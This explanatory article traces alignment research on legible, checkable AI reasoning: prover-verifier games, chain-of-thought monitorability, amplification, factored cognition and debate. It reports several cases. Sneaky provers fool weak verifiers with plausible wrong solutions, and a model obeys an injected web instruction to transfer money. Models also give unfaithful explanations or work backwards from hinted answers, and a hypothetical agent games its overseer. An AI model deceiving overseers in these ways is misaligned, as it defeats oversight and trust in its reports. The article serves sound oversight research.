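# Legible and externalized reasoning in AI alignment: how the proposals developed

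## What makes an answer or a piece of reasoning checkable

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Since about 2014, some alignment researchers have worked on getting systems to produce their answers, or the reasoning behind them, in a form that a weaker party can check. Legibility is how easily and accurately a reader can follow a text and judge whether it is correct. Externalized reasoning is reasoning that a system carries out in text that others can read, rather than inside its network.

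An overseer, either a person or a smaller model that people trust, has to judge the work of a stronger system. If the overseer could have done the work alone, it can redo the work and compare the results, which is tedious but possible. That stops working once the system writes software or proofs beyond the overseer's ability. Many oversight schemes then rely on a hypothesis that *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states explicitly, that telling good work from bad is easier than producing good work. This is a reasonable bet (a finished sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps an hour to solve), but it depends a great deal on what the system gives the overseer to look at.

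A school word problem shows this on a small scale. Aliya is 3 years old. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? The problem comes from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of an experiment in which a strong model wrote solutions and a much weaker one graded them. Imagine an overseer who can read English and multiply small numbers but would not have known where to start. The system might answer in any of these ways:

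- 45.
- Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9. Her father is 5 × 9 = 45.
- Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15. Her father is 5 × 15 = 75.

From the bare answer, the overseer can only check whether 45 is a believable age for a father, and 36 is believable too. The second version is much better because each line contains one small claim that the overseer can compare with the wording of the problem.

The last version goes wrong in its first line, which multiplies Aliya's age by 5, a number that applies to the father. Both multiplications are correct, so an overseer who checks only the arithmetic will accept 75. OpenAI's researchers got this solution by rewarding the strong model, in a role they called "sneaky", for wrong solutions that the weaker model judged correct. Two rounds of training earlier, the sneaky solution to the same problem contained an obvious arithmetic error, 5 × 9 = 36. The researchers then trained the weaker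 model on errors of that sort, and the strong model's errors changed.

### Three things to make legible

Some researchers who ask for legible AI want checkable answers, meaning answers that come with a justification the overseer can verify even if they could not have found the answer alone. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) borrowed its setting from the theory of proofs. A powerful but untrusted prover argues for an answer, which may be false, and a limited but trusted verifier decides whether to accept it. A good verifier should accept a correct argument for the right answer and reject every argument for a wrong one.

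How the prover arrived at 45 doesn't matter here. Kirchner and colleagues compare the arrangement to courts, which must publish written opinions that explain and support their decisions. Even if a judge decided on instinct, readers can still find flaws in the written opinion.

A different group wants the process itself to be legible. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, an organization then working on AI for literature review, centers on the contrast between judging a system by its results and judging it by whether each step is the right thing to do. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had launched one before, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. To solve the word problem this way, a designer would build one component that only turns the sentence about Shawna into a multiplication, and another that only does the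 same for the sentence about her father. The overseer would inspect each component's work separately, so the stray 5 would show up in the first component, before any age for the father existed.

Supervising a system's reasoning process, rather than its outcomes, is most attractive when results come too late to learn from. Ought's examples include forecasting a vaccine's effects over several decades. Ought also acknowledges that most real systems will fall somewhere between the two approaches, and that any neural network component has already learned from results to some extent.

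The remaining candidate is the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its final answer. This text can look just like a justification, but *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model produces its answer for people to read and its chain of thought to help it reach that answer. The chain of thought may therefore include things that no justification would. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) quotes a model that, after encountering an instruction planted in a web page, wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An overseer who saw only the answer, or only a tidy defense of it, might never learn why the model was transferring money.

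In practice, a model's working and its justification overlap. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that were easy to verify, and the model worked out its answers in that same text, so the text served as both. Much confusion in the literature comes from readers applying evidence about one to the other.

### Why a language model writes its working down

A language model is a large neural network that has learned to predict what comes next in a text by training on enormous amounts of writing, without anyone writing down the rules for doing so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training, and that these strategies are opaque even to the models' developers.

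The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. The network has a fixed number of layers, each working on what the layer below it computed, so one pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical analysis of the transformer (the design behind nearly all leading language models), puts the limit at one step per layer. A longer calculation has to spread over several passes.

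The text connects one pass to the next. The model adds its new token to the end, and the next pass takes the whole sequence as its input. Levy and colleagues compare this to being in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, where every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you walked in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would soon start writing down partial results, because the board is the only memory you have. (Real systems do save some internal numbers between passes, but only to avoid computing them again from the same text.) A model that solves the word problem this way writes "9" in one pass, and a later pass reads the 9 and multiplies it by 5.

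The design of transformers happens to help overseers. Korbak and colleagues argue that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning in a transformer must at some point go through the written text, where someone might read it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much reasoning can stay hidden. They define "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without a readable intermediate step, and they calculate upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. The models may well do less unseen reasoning than these limits allow.

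Two multiplications, however, are far too easy to require written steps. In a study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers who study the inside of networks gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the expression (4 + 5) * 3 to complete. It produced 27 straight away, and the researchers found the intermediate 9 represented inside the network. The father's age takes a calculation of about the same size. So when a model writes "Shawna is 9", it may have needed that step, or it may have added the line to an answer it already had. For this reason, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade working text only on hard tasks.

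### Easy to check, faithful, complete

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg formalized the contrast in 2020, according to the survey of earlier work in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026): a plausible explanation satisfies its reader, while a faithful one matches what went on inside the model. Completeness is a separate matter again. Emmons and colleagues call it coverage, and ask whether the text contains all the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same output. (Theorists of proof use "complete" in another sense, for a verifier that some prover can always convince of a truth.)

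These properties come apart even in the word problem. The cases below are hypothetical.

| Written working | What the network did | Easy to check? | Faithful? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 9; 5 × 9 = 45 | Computed 9, then multiplied it by 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 × 3 = 9; 5 × 9 = 45 | Recalled 45 from a copy of the problem in its training text | Yes | No | Yes |
| 13 × 13 = 19; 15 × 19 = 55 | Wrote every number with 10 added, and subtracted the 10 before using it | No | Yes | Yes, once decoded |
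| Shawna is 9, so 45 | Computed 9, then multiplied it by 5 | Partly | Yes | No |
| 3 × 5 = 15; 5 × 15 = 75 | Misread the sentence about Shawna | Yes, with care | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows contain the same text, so an overseer can't tell them apart by reading, however carefully. This is the basic difficulty with faithfulness, which is a relation between the text and something the overseer can't see.

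Real models can produce explanations that are easy to check but unfaithful. When Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Every step is correct and easy to verify, but the researchers found no sign that the network had added that way. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Because the model was asked only after it had answered, the example shows an unfaithful justification, not unfaithful reasoning written on the way to an answer.

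The same study also examined a model's written working. The researchers asked for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, and mentioned that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine unaided. The researchers could see from its internal computation that it worked backwards from the suggested 4 to the 0.8 it needed, then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When they changed the suggested answer, the working changed to match. With a simpler problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation that it wrote down, even when given a misleading hint. These are a few hand-picked prompts, and Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short ones. The examples therefore show that written working can either match or misrepresent the model's computation, but they reveal little about how often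 each happens.

The coded row, 13 × 13 = 19, adapts an example from Levy and colleagues, who imagine a program that writes a number sequence with 10 added to every term. They would not call such text a faithful explanation, because they judge it by what the words ordinarily mean. The row matches the process exactly if judged by what its symbols do in the computation, but a verifier who read it literally would reject a correct answer. Similarly, under the scoring scheme of Emmons and colleagues, reasoning written in a language the user can't read gets no marks for legibility but can still get full marks for coverage.

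In the row that ends in 75, the working is faithful and the answer is wrong. A faithful record of a mistake is useful because it shows the overseer where the mistake happened. But a model could have written the same two lines by starting from 75, perhaps because the user had suggested it, and dividing by 5 to find a suitable age for Shawna. How the model reached 75 doesn't matter for correcting the sum, but it matters a lot for deciding whether to trust the model with anything else.

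How much unfaithfulness matters therefore depends on what the overseer wants to know. To confirm that the father is 45, the overseer only needs to check that 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45, whatever happened in the network. But an unfaithful text can be worse than none if the overseer wants to know what the system is trying to do. Korbak and colleagues take a middle position on working text, which seems right. They argue that it can be worth reading even if it doesn't represent the whole process, as long as nobody treats a lack of warning signs in it as proof of safety.

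### What reinforcement learning strengthens

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring many of its attempts at a task. Each attempt receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the network so that whatever raised the reward becomes more likely. The developer chooses only the score, so training can also reinforce behavior the developer did not intend.

If the reward is 1 for an answer of 45 and 0 for anything else, every row of the table except the last earns the same reward, including the one in code. Korbak and colleagues describe the training of current reasoning models in roughly these terms. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training changes the written reasoning only through its contribution to that answer, much as it does the network's internal numbers. This gives the model no incentive to leave embarrassing material out of its reasoning, which is good,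 but it also gives the model no incentive to reason in plain English. For that, overseers depend on habits the model picked up from human writing.

If the reward instead depends on the overseer's approval, clear solutions become more common, but so does the fluent solution that arrives at 75 if the overseer approves it. The OpenAI experiment avoided this only because the researchers had the correct answers and could reward the helpful role for being both convincing and right. Alignment researchers have no such answers for the problems that worry them most.

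Between 2014 and 2018, researchers asked how much an overseer must understand about a system to judge it, and suggested breaking hard questions into easy ones. In 2021 Anil and colleagues turned checking into a training game between two networks, and around the same time others began teaching language models to write down their thoughts. In 2022 Ought argued for supervising steps instead of outcomes, and Tamera Lanham proposed using externalized reasoning for oversight. In 2023 Fabien Roger put forward hypotheses about AIs that would have to plan in readable text, and researchers ran experiments on whether written reasoning is faithful. OpenAI introduced legibility training and its first reasoning models in 2024. By 2025 a number of researchers were urging developers not to apply training to the written reasoning, so that overseers could keep learning from it. Much of the debate since then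 has been about how long that reasoning will stay readable.

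## Overseers who must understand what they judge, 2014 to 2018

In December 2014 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, suggested building AI systems that choose actions by predicting what a person would think of them. Most people who wrote about AI safety at the time expected advanced systems to pursue goals, and worried about making those goals agreeable to humans. Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes a machine called Arthur and a human called Hugh, whom Christiano calls the overseer. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

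Hugh should give higher ratings to actions he expects to turn out better, so consequences still count, but only as far as he can judge them. In chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh thinks is good, even if there is a brilliant move that Hugh can't appreciate. Christiano accepts that this limits each decision to the lesser of Hugh's ability and Arthur's, but he gets around the limit by making the decisions smaller. For example, Hugh could rate how Arthur explores possible lines of play instead of rating the final move. Because Arthur only predicts the ratings, they can be the ones Hugh would give if he thought hard about each of billions of tiny choices. A system made of such choices could be much smarter than Hugh.

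Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage than they would in a system with the wrong goal. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker, which Hugh will probably notice, whereas a system with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur might still start pursuing goals in its internal calculations, including the goal of finding actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. Christiano addresses this in one bullet point, in a list of details he had otherwise left out. He proposes that Hugh's approval should govern the internal steps too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. Hugh would not approve of a search for ways to fool him. This is already close to supervising a process instead of its results, and it only works if Hugh can follow what Arthur is thinking. Christiano suggests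 giving Hugh enough time and resources to understand Arthur's thoughts, having several instances of Hugh keep track of them together, or approving only those internal changes that Arthur can make comprehensible.

### What the agent knows and the overseer doesn't

In the 2014 essay, Christiano was pessimistic about building such an agent by black-box search, which tests candidate systems on their behavior with little view of their insides. He later withdrew that conclusion and came to think that black-box search, or the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks, could probably produce approval-directed agents. He made agents built this way his priority. They are harder for Hugh to oversee, because he sees little beyond what Arthur produces.

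Suppose that an agent writes short stories, and a better writer scores them for quality and originality. The agent copies its latest story from a magazine that folded decades ago and changes the names. The overseer could have written a better story herself, but she gives this one full marks because she doesn't know where the text came from. In the example of Shawna's father, it didn't matter how the system arrived at 45. Here it matters a lot, because the same words deserve a high score only if the agent wrote them itself.

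Christiano named this the informed oversight problem in 2016. *Informed oversight*, a page on the explanatory wiki Arbital, states it formally. An overseer B wants to maximize some quantity U, and an agent A produces an output y and receives the reward B(y). If B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, roughly meaning that A can't tell in advance where the estimate is off, then A does best for the overseer by maximizing its reward. The copied story breaks this condition because the agent knows exactly where the score is too high, and the overseer's greater talent doesn't help her.

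*Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, by William Saunders, examines a proposal Christiano had raised for rewarding the agent for explaining itself. The agent chooses an action and an explanation together, and its reward is the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders objects that this goes wrong wherever a good explanation would lower the evaluation. To illustrate with invented numbers, the copied story gets 9 points if the agent keeps quiet. If the agent confesses, the evaluation falls to 1 and the explanation adds 3, for a total of 4. An honest, mediocre story with a full explanation gets 5 plus 3, or 8, so the agent still scores highest by copying and keeping quiet. A bigger bonus for informative explanations would make the honest story score higher in this example. But someone has to measure how informative the explanation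 is, and an overseer who has never heard of the magazine will not notice that the explanation leaves it out.

Taylor and colleagues (2016) included informed oversight among eight alignment topics they thought machine learning researchers could usefully work on.

### Copies consulting copies

If the overseer needs to know more than the agent, developers need a way to get such an overseer. In January 2016 Christiano described one that nobody could build. A person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offered it as his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment, while admitting that it had plenty of problems. A developer could build a version that uses a real prediction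 algorithm instead of the perfect imitation. That version would be no more capable than the algorithm, and Christiano said he didn't know whether it would even be as capable.

Two years later Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. It involves a human expert H and a model X that starts out answering at random. Four processes run side by side:

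1. H takes a question and asks a series of smaller questions. X answers each of them, and H combines the answers into an answer to the original question. The system records every decision that H makes.
2. Another model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions in the same way, at no cost in human time.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without asking any smaller questions.

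At first X is useless, so H can answer only questions that need no help, and X learns those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by relying on X for the simple parts, and X learns those answers in turn. H and X together are always slightly more capable than X alone.

One of the five test tasks involves 64 numbered boxes, each containing a slip with the number of a box, possibly its own. No two slips have the same number. The task is to find where you end up if you start at, say, box 5 and follow the slips 64 times. This question can be split into two questions of 32 moves each, with the second starting from the box where the first ended. After six rounds of halving, each remaining question requires opening one box. An expert who only knows how to halve the question and look in a box can therefore supervise a model that eventually answers the full question directly.

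The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, though they used about twice the computation per question. Amplification required less human knowledge, because it needed tens of thousands of examples of the much simpler skill of splitting questions into smaller ones, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. However, the "human" in these experiments was a hand-written algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

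Amplification also limits what the overseer can read, because X learns only the final answers. Christiano and colleagues discard the tree of smaller questions after training, and expect the model's own procedure to be quite different. They want this flexibility because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. But it means the overseer can read the reasoning only in the training material. The finished model gives an answer of 45 with no working, and the overseer has to trust that good training data produced a good model.

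### Thinking in fifteen-minute pieces

In 2018, Ought took up the question of whether thinking can be divided up like this. Its *Factored Cognition* starts from what you could find out in 15 minutes with a computer. You could do much more if, in those 15 minutes, you could hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes by its own clock. Ought wanted to know which tasks you still couldn't do if each copy also had 100 copies.

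In Ought's design, each question gets a workspace where one person can write notes, ask smaller questions or reply. Each smaller question opens a new workspace for someone else, who sees that question but none of the workspaces above it. Questions can contain pointers, which are references to a longer document that a worker can open one part at a time.

Take an invented example, with five smaller questions for each question and three levels below the top:

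| Level | Workers | One of the questions | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | Will this dam pay for itself within 20 years? | 15 minutes |
| One down | 5 | What will the dam cost to build? | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Two down | 25 | What will the concrete cost? | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| Three down | 125 | What price per cubic meter appears in this quotation? | 31 hours 15 minutes |

That makes 156 workers and 39 hours of work, though it could take about an hour if everyone asked their smaller questions at once. No worker sees all of the work. The person reading the quotation need not know that there is a dam, and the person at the top sees five short answers but not the pages they are based on.

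If each question were split into 100 smaller ones, as in Ought's thought experiment, a tree three levels deep would need more than a million workers. Ought didn't intend to run such trees in full. If splitting questions worked, machine learning could eventually imitate whole branches, as in amplification.

This approach is attractive for oversight because all the reasoning passes through short written messages. A harmful answer would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed one at a time. Ought considered this a much better starting point than an opaque system, but far from a guarantee. Ought's later *Factored Cognition* tutorial links such decompositions to process-based systems, in which people supervise the steps directly.

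Workers who each see only one piece can miss problems that involve several. If the workers on the cost branch use 2010 prices and those on the revenue branch use 2020 prices, each answer is correct but the total is wrong, and nobody will notice unless someone thought to ask for the year. A worker who answers one question and leaves can't warn a colleague who proposes something the worker has already tried, as people do in meetings. Individual errors also add up. If each of the 156 workers is right 99% of the time and nobody catches anyone else's mistakes, the whole tree is free of errors only about one time in five.

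### What happened when people tried it

By July 2018, Ought had run only informal experiments in which a single person did all the splitting of questions into smaller ones. We can learn little from them, because someone who wrote the original question can hardly forget it while working on the smaller ones.

From September to November 2018 Ben Goldhaber, with input from Ought, ran a stricter experiment with 103 volunteer programmers. They worked in a relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before passing them to someone new. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain ran to 41 players, and a one-line bug survived to the end of it because nobody could find it in ten minutes.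 Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who wrote up the game, did not conclude that splitting up work fails, because the players were inexperienced, nobody had rigorously compared them with people working alone, and the work passed along a line instead of branching into a tree.

Ought (2020) then tested the tree on judging arguments, the job that matters most to an overseer. An expert read a Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film has a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and then argued for it using subclaims and short quotations, even when it was false. Another expert added quotations to undermine each step. Judges saw each step in isolation and estimated how likely it was to hold. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole argument failed.

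Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, which shows that they couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge. Arguments helped somewhat:

| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims that they accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

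Of the 49 arguments that Ought analyzed, 25 were for false claims, so rejecting everything would have given 51% correct verdicts. The figures also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the cutoffs for each row after seeing the data. For the bottom row, they took nearly the lowest estimate that any judge gave for a step and accepted the step if that estimate exceeded 23%. With a more ordinary rule (the 25th percentile of the estimates and a cutoff of 50%), only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed a great deal about the same step.

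Nine false claims passed under that rule, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could respond only with quotations, and no quotation from the review could show that the argument had skipped a step.

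Ought listed many reasons for caution. Its own staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited small trees. The experiment showed people catching some bad arguments a step at a time, but it didn't establish that two levels of argument work better than one. The whole approach depends on deeper trees giving better judgments, which the experiment didn't test.

### Two agents and a judge

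*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the role of Ought's opposing expert to a machine. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge awards the win to the one that said the most true and useful things. The scheme rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first argues that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents treated as decisive, not every consideration about Alaska and Bali. Amplification also breaks a question into parts, but independent copies of the model answer those parts, whereas each agent in a debate is defending a side.

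Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks one party's evidence can handle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, to settle how many primes there are below some huge number, one agent states the total and the total for the lower half. The other says which half is wrong, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real ones won't have. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the honest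 side can win with a limited amount. In the much simpler 2018 experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the two agents chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Nobody yet to do the reasoning

Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but used pixels because dialogue models in 2018 were far from human performance and hard even to evaluate. Christiano and colleagues used an algorithm in place of a human expert, and thought that learning to imitate a real one might take a high-quality language model. Ought used people, and estimated in May 2018 that training a model to replace a tree of them on rich subjects would require machine learning substantially better than any that existed. The researchers had worked out in some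 detail how an overseer might follow a chain of reasoning one step at a time, but they had no machine that could write out such a chain.

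## A training game for checkable answers, 2021

In August 2021 Anil and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, studied checkable answers without needing a machine that could argue in English. They trained two small neural networks together, one to prove and one to check, and let training determine the form of the proofs. They designed the scoring and hoped it would produce a trustworthy procedure, whereas the researchers behind amplification and debate had designed the procedure itself and hoped that following it would lead to the truth.

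### Proofs you can question

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares the written proofs behind the class NP to a proof in a book, where the reader can check every line but can't ask the writer anything. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff worked out what changes if the reader can ask questions and toss coins. Theorists call this an interactive proof.

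In a standard illustration, a color-blind woman holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. A friend claims they have different colors. She puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether she swapped them. If the colors differ, the friend always knows. If they don't, he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

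The friend is the prover and the woman is the verifier. Her procedure is complete because an honest friend always passes. It is also sound, except for the 1 in 1,024 chance that a dishonest friend passes, which theorists call the soundness error. With such errors allowed, interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, as Adi Shamir proved in 1992. Debate with ideal debaters reaches the same large class.

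A theorist designing one of these systems writes the verifier's procedure by hand, then proves that no prover can make it accept a false claim. Anil and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn such a procedure by training against a prover.

### How the game scores its players

Every problem in the 2021 game has a yes-or-no answer. The prover sees the problem and sends one message. The verifier combines the message with whatever it can see of the problem, then gives a probability that the answer is yes.

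Suppose a verifier must decide whether each of 100 images contains a blue plus sign, and 50 of them do. Recall is the share of those 50 images that the verifier accepts. Precision is the share of accepted images that contain a blue plus. Anil and colleagues wanted perfect recall to be possible, meaning that at least one prover could get all 50 accepted. They wanted perfect precision to be guaranteed, meaning that no prover could get any of the other 50 accepted. The verifier can't force a prover to be helpful, so a prover can always ruin recall by sending gibberish, but the verifier can protect precision by not accepting images on the basis of gibberish.

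Anil and colleagues gave the two networks different goals. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not yes is correct. When the correct answer is yes, both networks gain from a convincing message. When it is no, the prover gains by misleading the verifier, which gains by answering no anyway.

The training works through losses, which are numbers that it tries to push down:

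- The verifier's loss is the average of −log(the probability that the verifier gives to the correct answer).
- The prover's loss is the average of −log(the probability that the verifier gives to "yes").

If an image has no blue plus and the verifier gives yes a probability of 0.1, it has given the correct answer 0.9, so its loss is 0.11 (using natural logarithms). The prover's loss is 2.30. If the image does have a blue plus and the verifier gives yes a probability of 0.9, each network has a loss of 0.11. The logarithm makes the loss very large for confident mistakes. The verifier's loss would be 4.61 if it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.01, and infinite if it gave it a probability of zero.

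### Who commits first

Each network's strategy is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anil and colleagues asked what happens when one player must choose its strategy before the other, and when the players learn which problem they face before or after choosing. There are eight possible orders.

For each order they looked at the equilibria, where neither player can reduce its own loss by changing strategy. When the players choose at the same time, this is called a Nash equilibrium. When one player leads, it also takes into account how the other will respond, and the result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Ideally, the equilibria would be exactly the complete and sound ways of proving and checking.

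| Order of play | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players together, problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
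| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |

A trivial verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the problem. If the problem is a single image with a blue plus, the rule "always answer yes" is correct for that image, so the verifier has no reason to check anything. The same rule would fail on an image without a blue plus.

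The coordination problem arises when the players choose their strategies at the same time. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to make them meaningful, and the verifier is right to ignore meaningless messages. Neither player can fix this by changing only its own strategy.

The flood-the-zone failure is the most instructive because being informative hurts the prover. Anil and colleagues show this with a small problem. A bit, hidden from the verifier, is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the correct answer is yes if it is 1. The prover commits either to reporting the bit accurately or to always sending the same meaningless symbol, and the verifier then adopts the best rule for reading its messages.

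If the prover reports accurately, the verifier gets every answer right. That means it gives yes a probability of zero whenever the bit is 0, so the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover always sends the meaningless symbol, the verifier can do no better than 0.5, and the prover's loss is only 0.69. (The paper's appendix gives this figure as 1, which is the same quantity with logarithms to base 2.) Partly informative messages fall in between:

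| Probability of "yes" when the answer is yes | Probability of "yes" when the answer is no | Prover's average loss | Verifier's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.01 |

When the verifier's probability of yes is 0.9 on true cases and 0.1 on false ones, the prover's loss is 0.11 on the true cases and 2.30 on the false ones, for an average of 1.20. Information that raises the verifier's probability on true cases lowers it by the same amount on false ones, and under a logarithmic loss the fall adds more to the loss than the rise removes. A prover that moves first therefore does best by giving the verifier no useful information. The name comes from the media tactic of putting out so much rubbish that people can no longer tell what is true. A gentler loss, such as 1 minus the probability of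 yes, wouldn't solve the problem, because the average would be 0.5 in every row and the prover would still gain nothing by being informative.

Now suppose the verifier moves first. It commits to a probability of 0.99 when it receives the message "1" and 0.01 when it receives anything else, and the rules forbid the prover to send "1" when the bit is 0. If the prover always sends the meaningless symbol, its loss is now 4.61 every time, because the verifier no longer adjusts its probabilities to the prover's strategy. The prover does best by sending "1", and so proving that the bit is 1, whenever that is true. This lowers its average loss to 2.31, although its loss is still 4.61 when the bit is 0.

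The general proof assumes that the verifier has a perfectly complete and sound rule available. With that rule its loss is zero, because the prover can't fool it and gains by supplying correct proofs. Any other rule gives it a positive loss, because either it rejects a true case whatever the prover sends or some message gets a false case accepted. A verifier that moves first will therefore always choose a perfect rule. The argument requires a prover that is good at finding tricks, though not necessarily an honest one. A weak prover might never discover that a rule is unsound, leaving the verifier no reason to change it.

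### Will training find the good equilibrium?

An equilibrium is of little use if training doesn't reach it, so Anil and colleagues studied whether it does in a slightly larger version of the one-bit problem, called the binary erasure channel. The name comes from a model of a communication line where each bit either arrives intact or is lost. The prover can send "0" only when the bit is 0 and "1" only when the bit is 1, but it can always send one of several blanks.

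Suppose the prover sends "1" in half of the true cases and a blank in all other cases. A third of the blanks then come from true cases, so the verifier learns to put the probability that a case is true at 0.33 when it sees a blank and at nearly 1 when it sees a "1". The prover can reduce its loss by sending "1" more often in true cases. Once it does so nine times out of ten, only one blank in eleven comes from a true case, and the verifier's probability for a blank falls to 0.09. This continues until the verifier treats a blank as a no.

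Anil and colleagues proved that ordinary training follows this path when the players adjust together, provided the verifier learns much faster than the prover. If the prover leads, its updates account for the fact that every honest "1" makes its blanks less believable, and it ends up sending only blanks instead. For a leading verifier, they showed only that training reaches the good equilibrium if it starts close to it.

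Anil and colleagues used the simultaneous version in their experiments, because training a leader properly takes a lot of computation to work out how the other player will respond. They had proved that the equilibria with a leading verifier are also equilibria of the simultaneous game, so they could look for any equilibrium in the simultaneous game and then test whether it was a good one.

### Testing a frozen verifier

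The verifier's accuracy during training is a poor test of whether it has learned to check answers. If the prover sends A whenever the answer is yes and B whenever it is no, the verifier could learn this code and get everything right without ever looking at the problem. Anil and colleagues call such a giveaway the prover's "tell". A verifier that relied on it would answer yes to every problem if the prover always sent A.

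They therefore froze the verifier after training and attacked it in two ways. They kept training the prover against it and, separately, discarded the prover and used a powerful optimizer to adjust each message directly until the verifier was as likely as possible to answer yes. These attacks match the two good orders in the table, where the verifier commits first and the prover then responds either in general or to a particular problem. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that withstands both attacks might still accept some false proof that they failed to find.

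For comparison, they trained a second verifier with a fully cooperative prover, whose goal was always the correct answer. That verifier received no deceptive messages in training.
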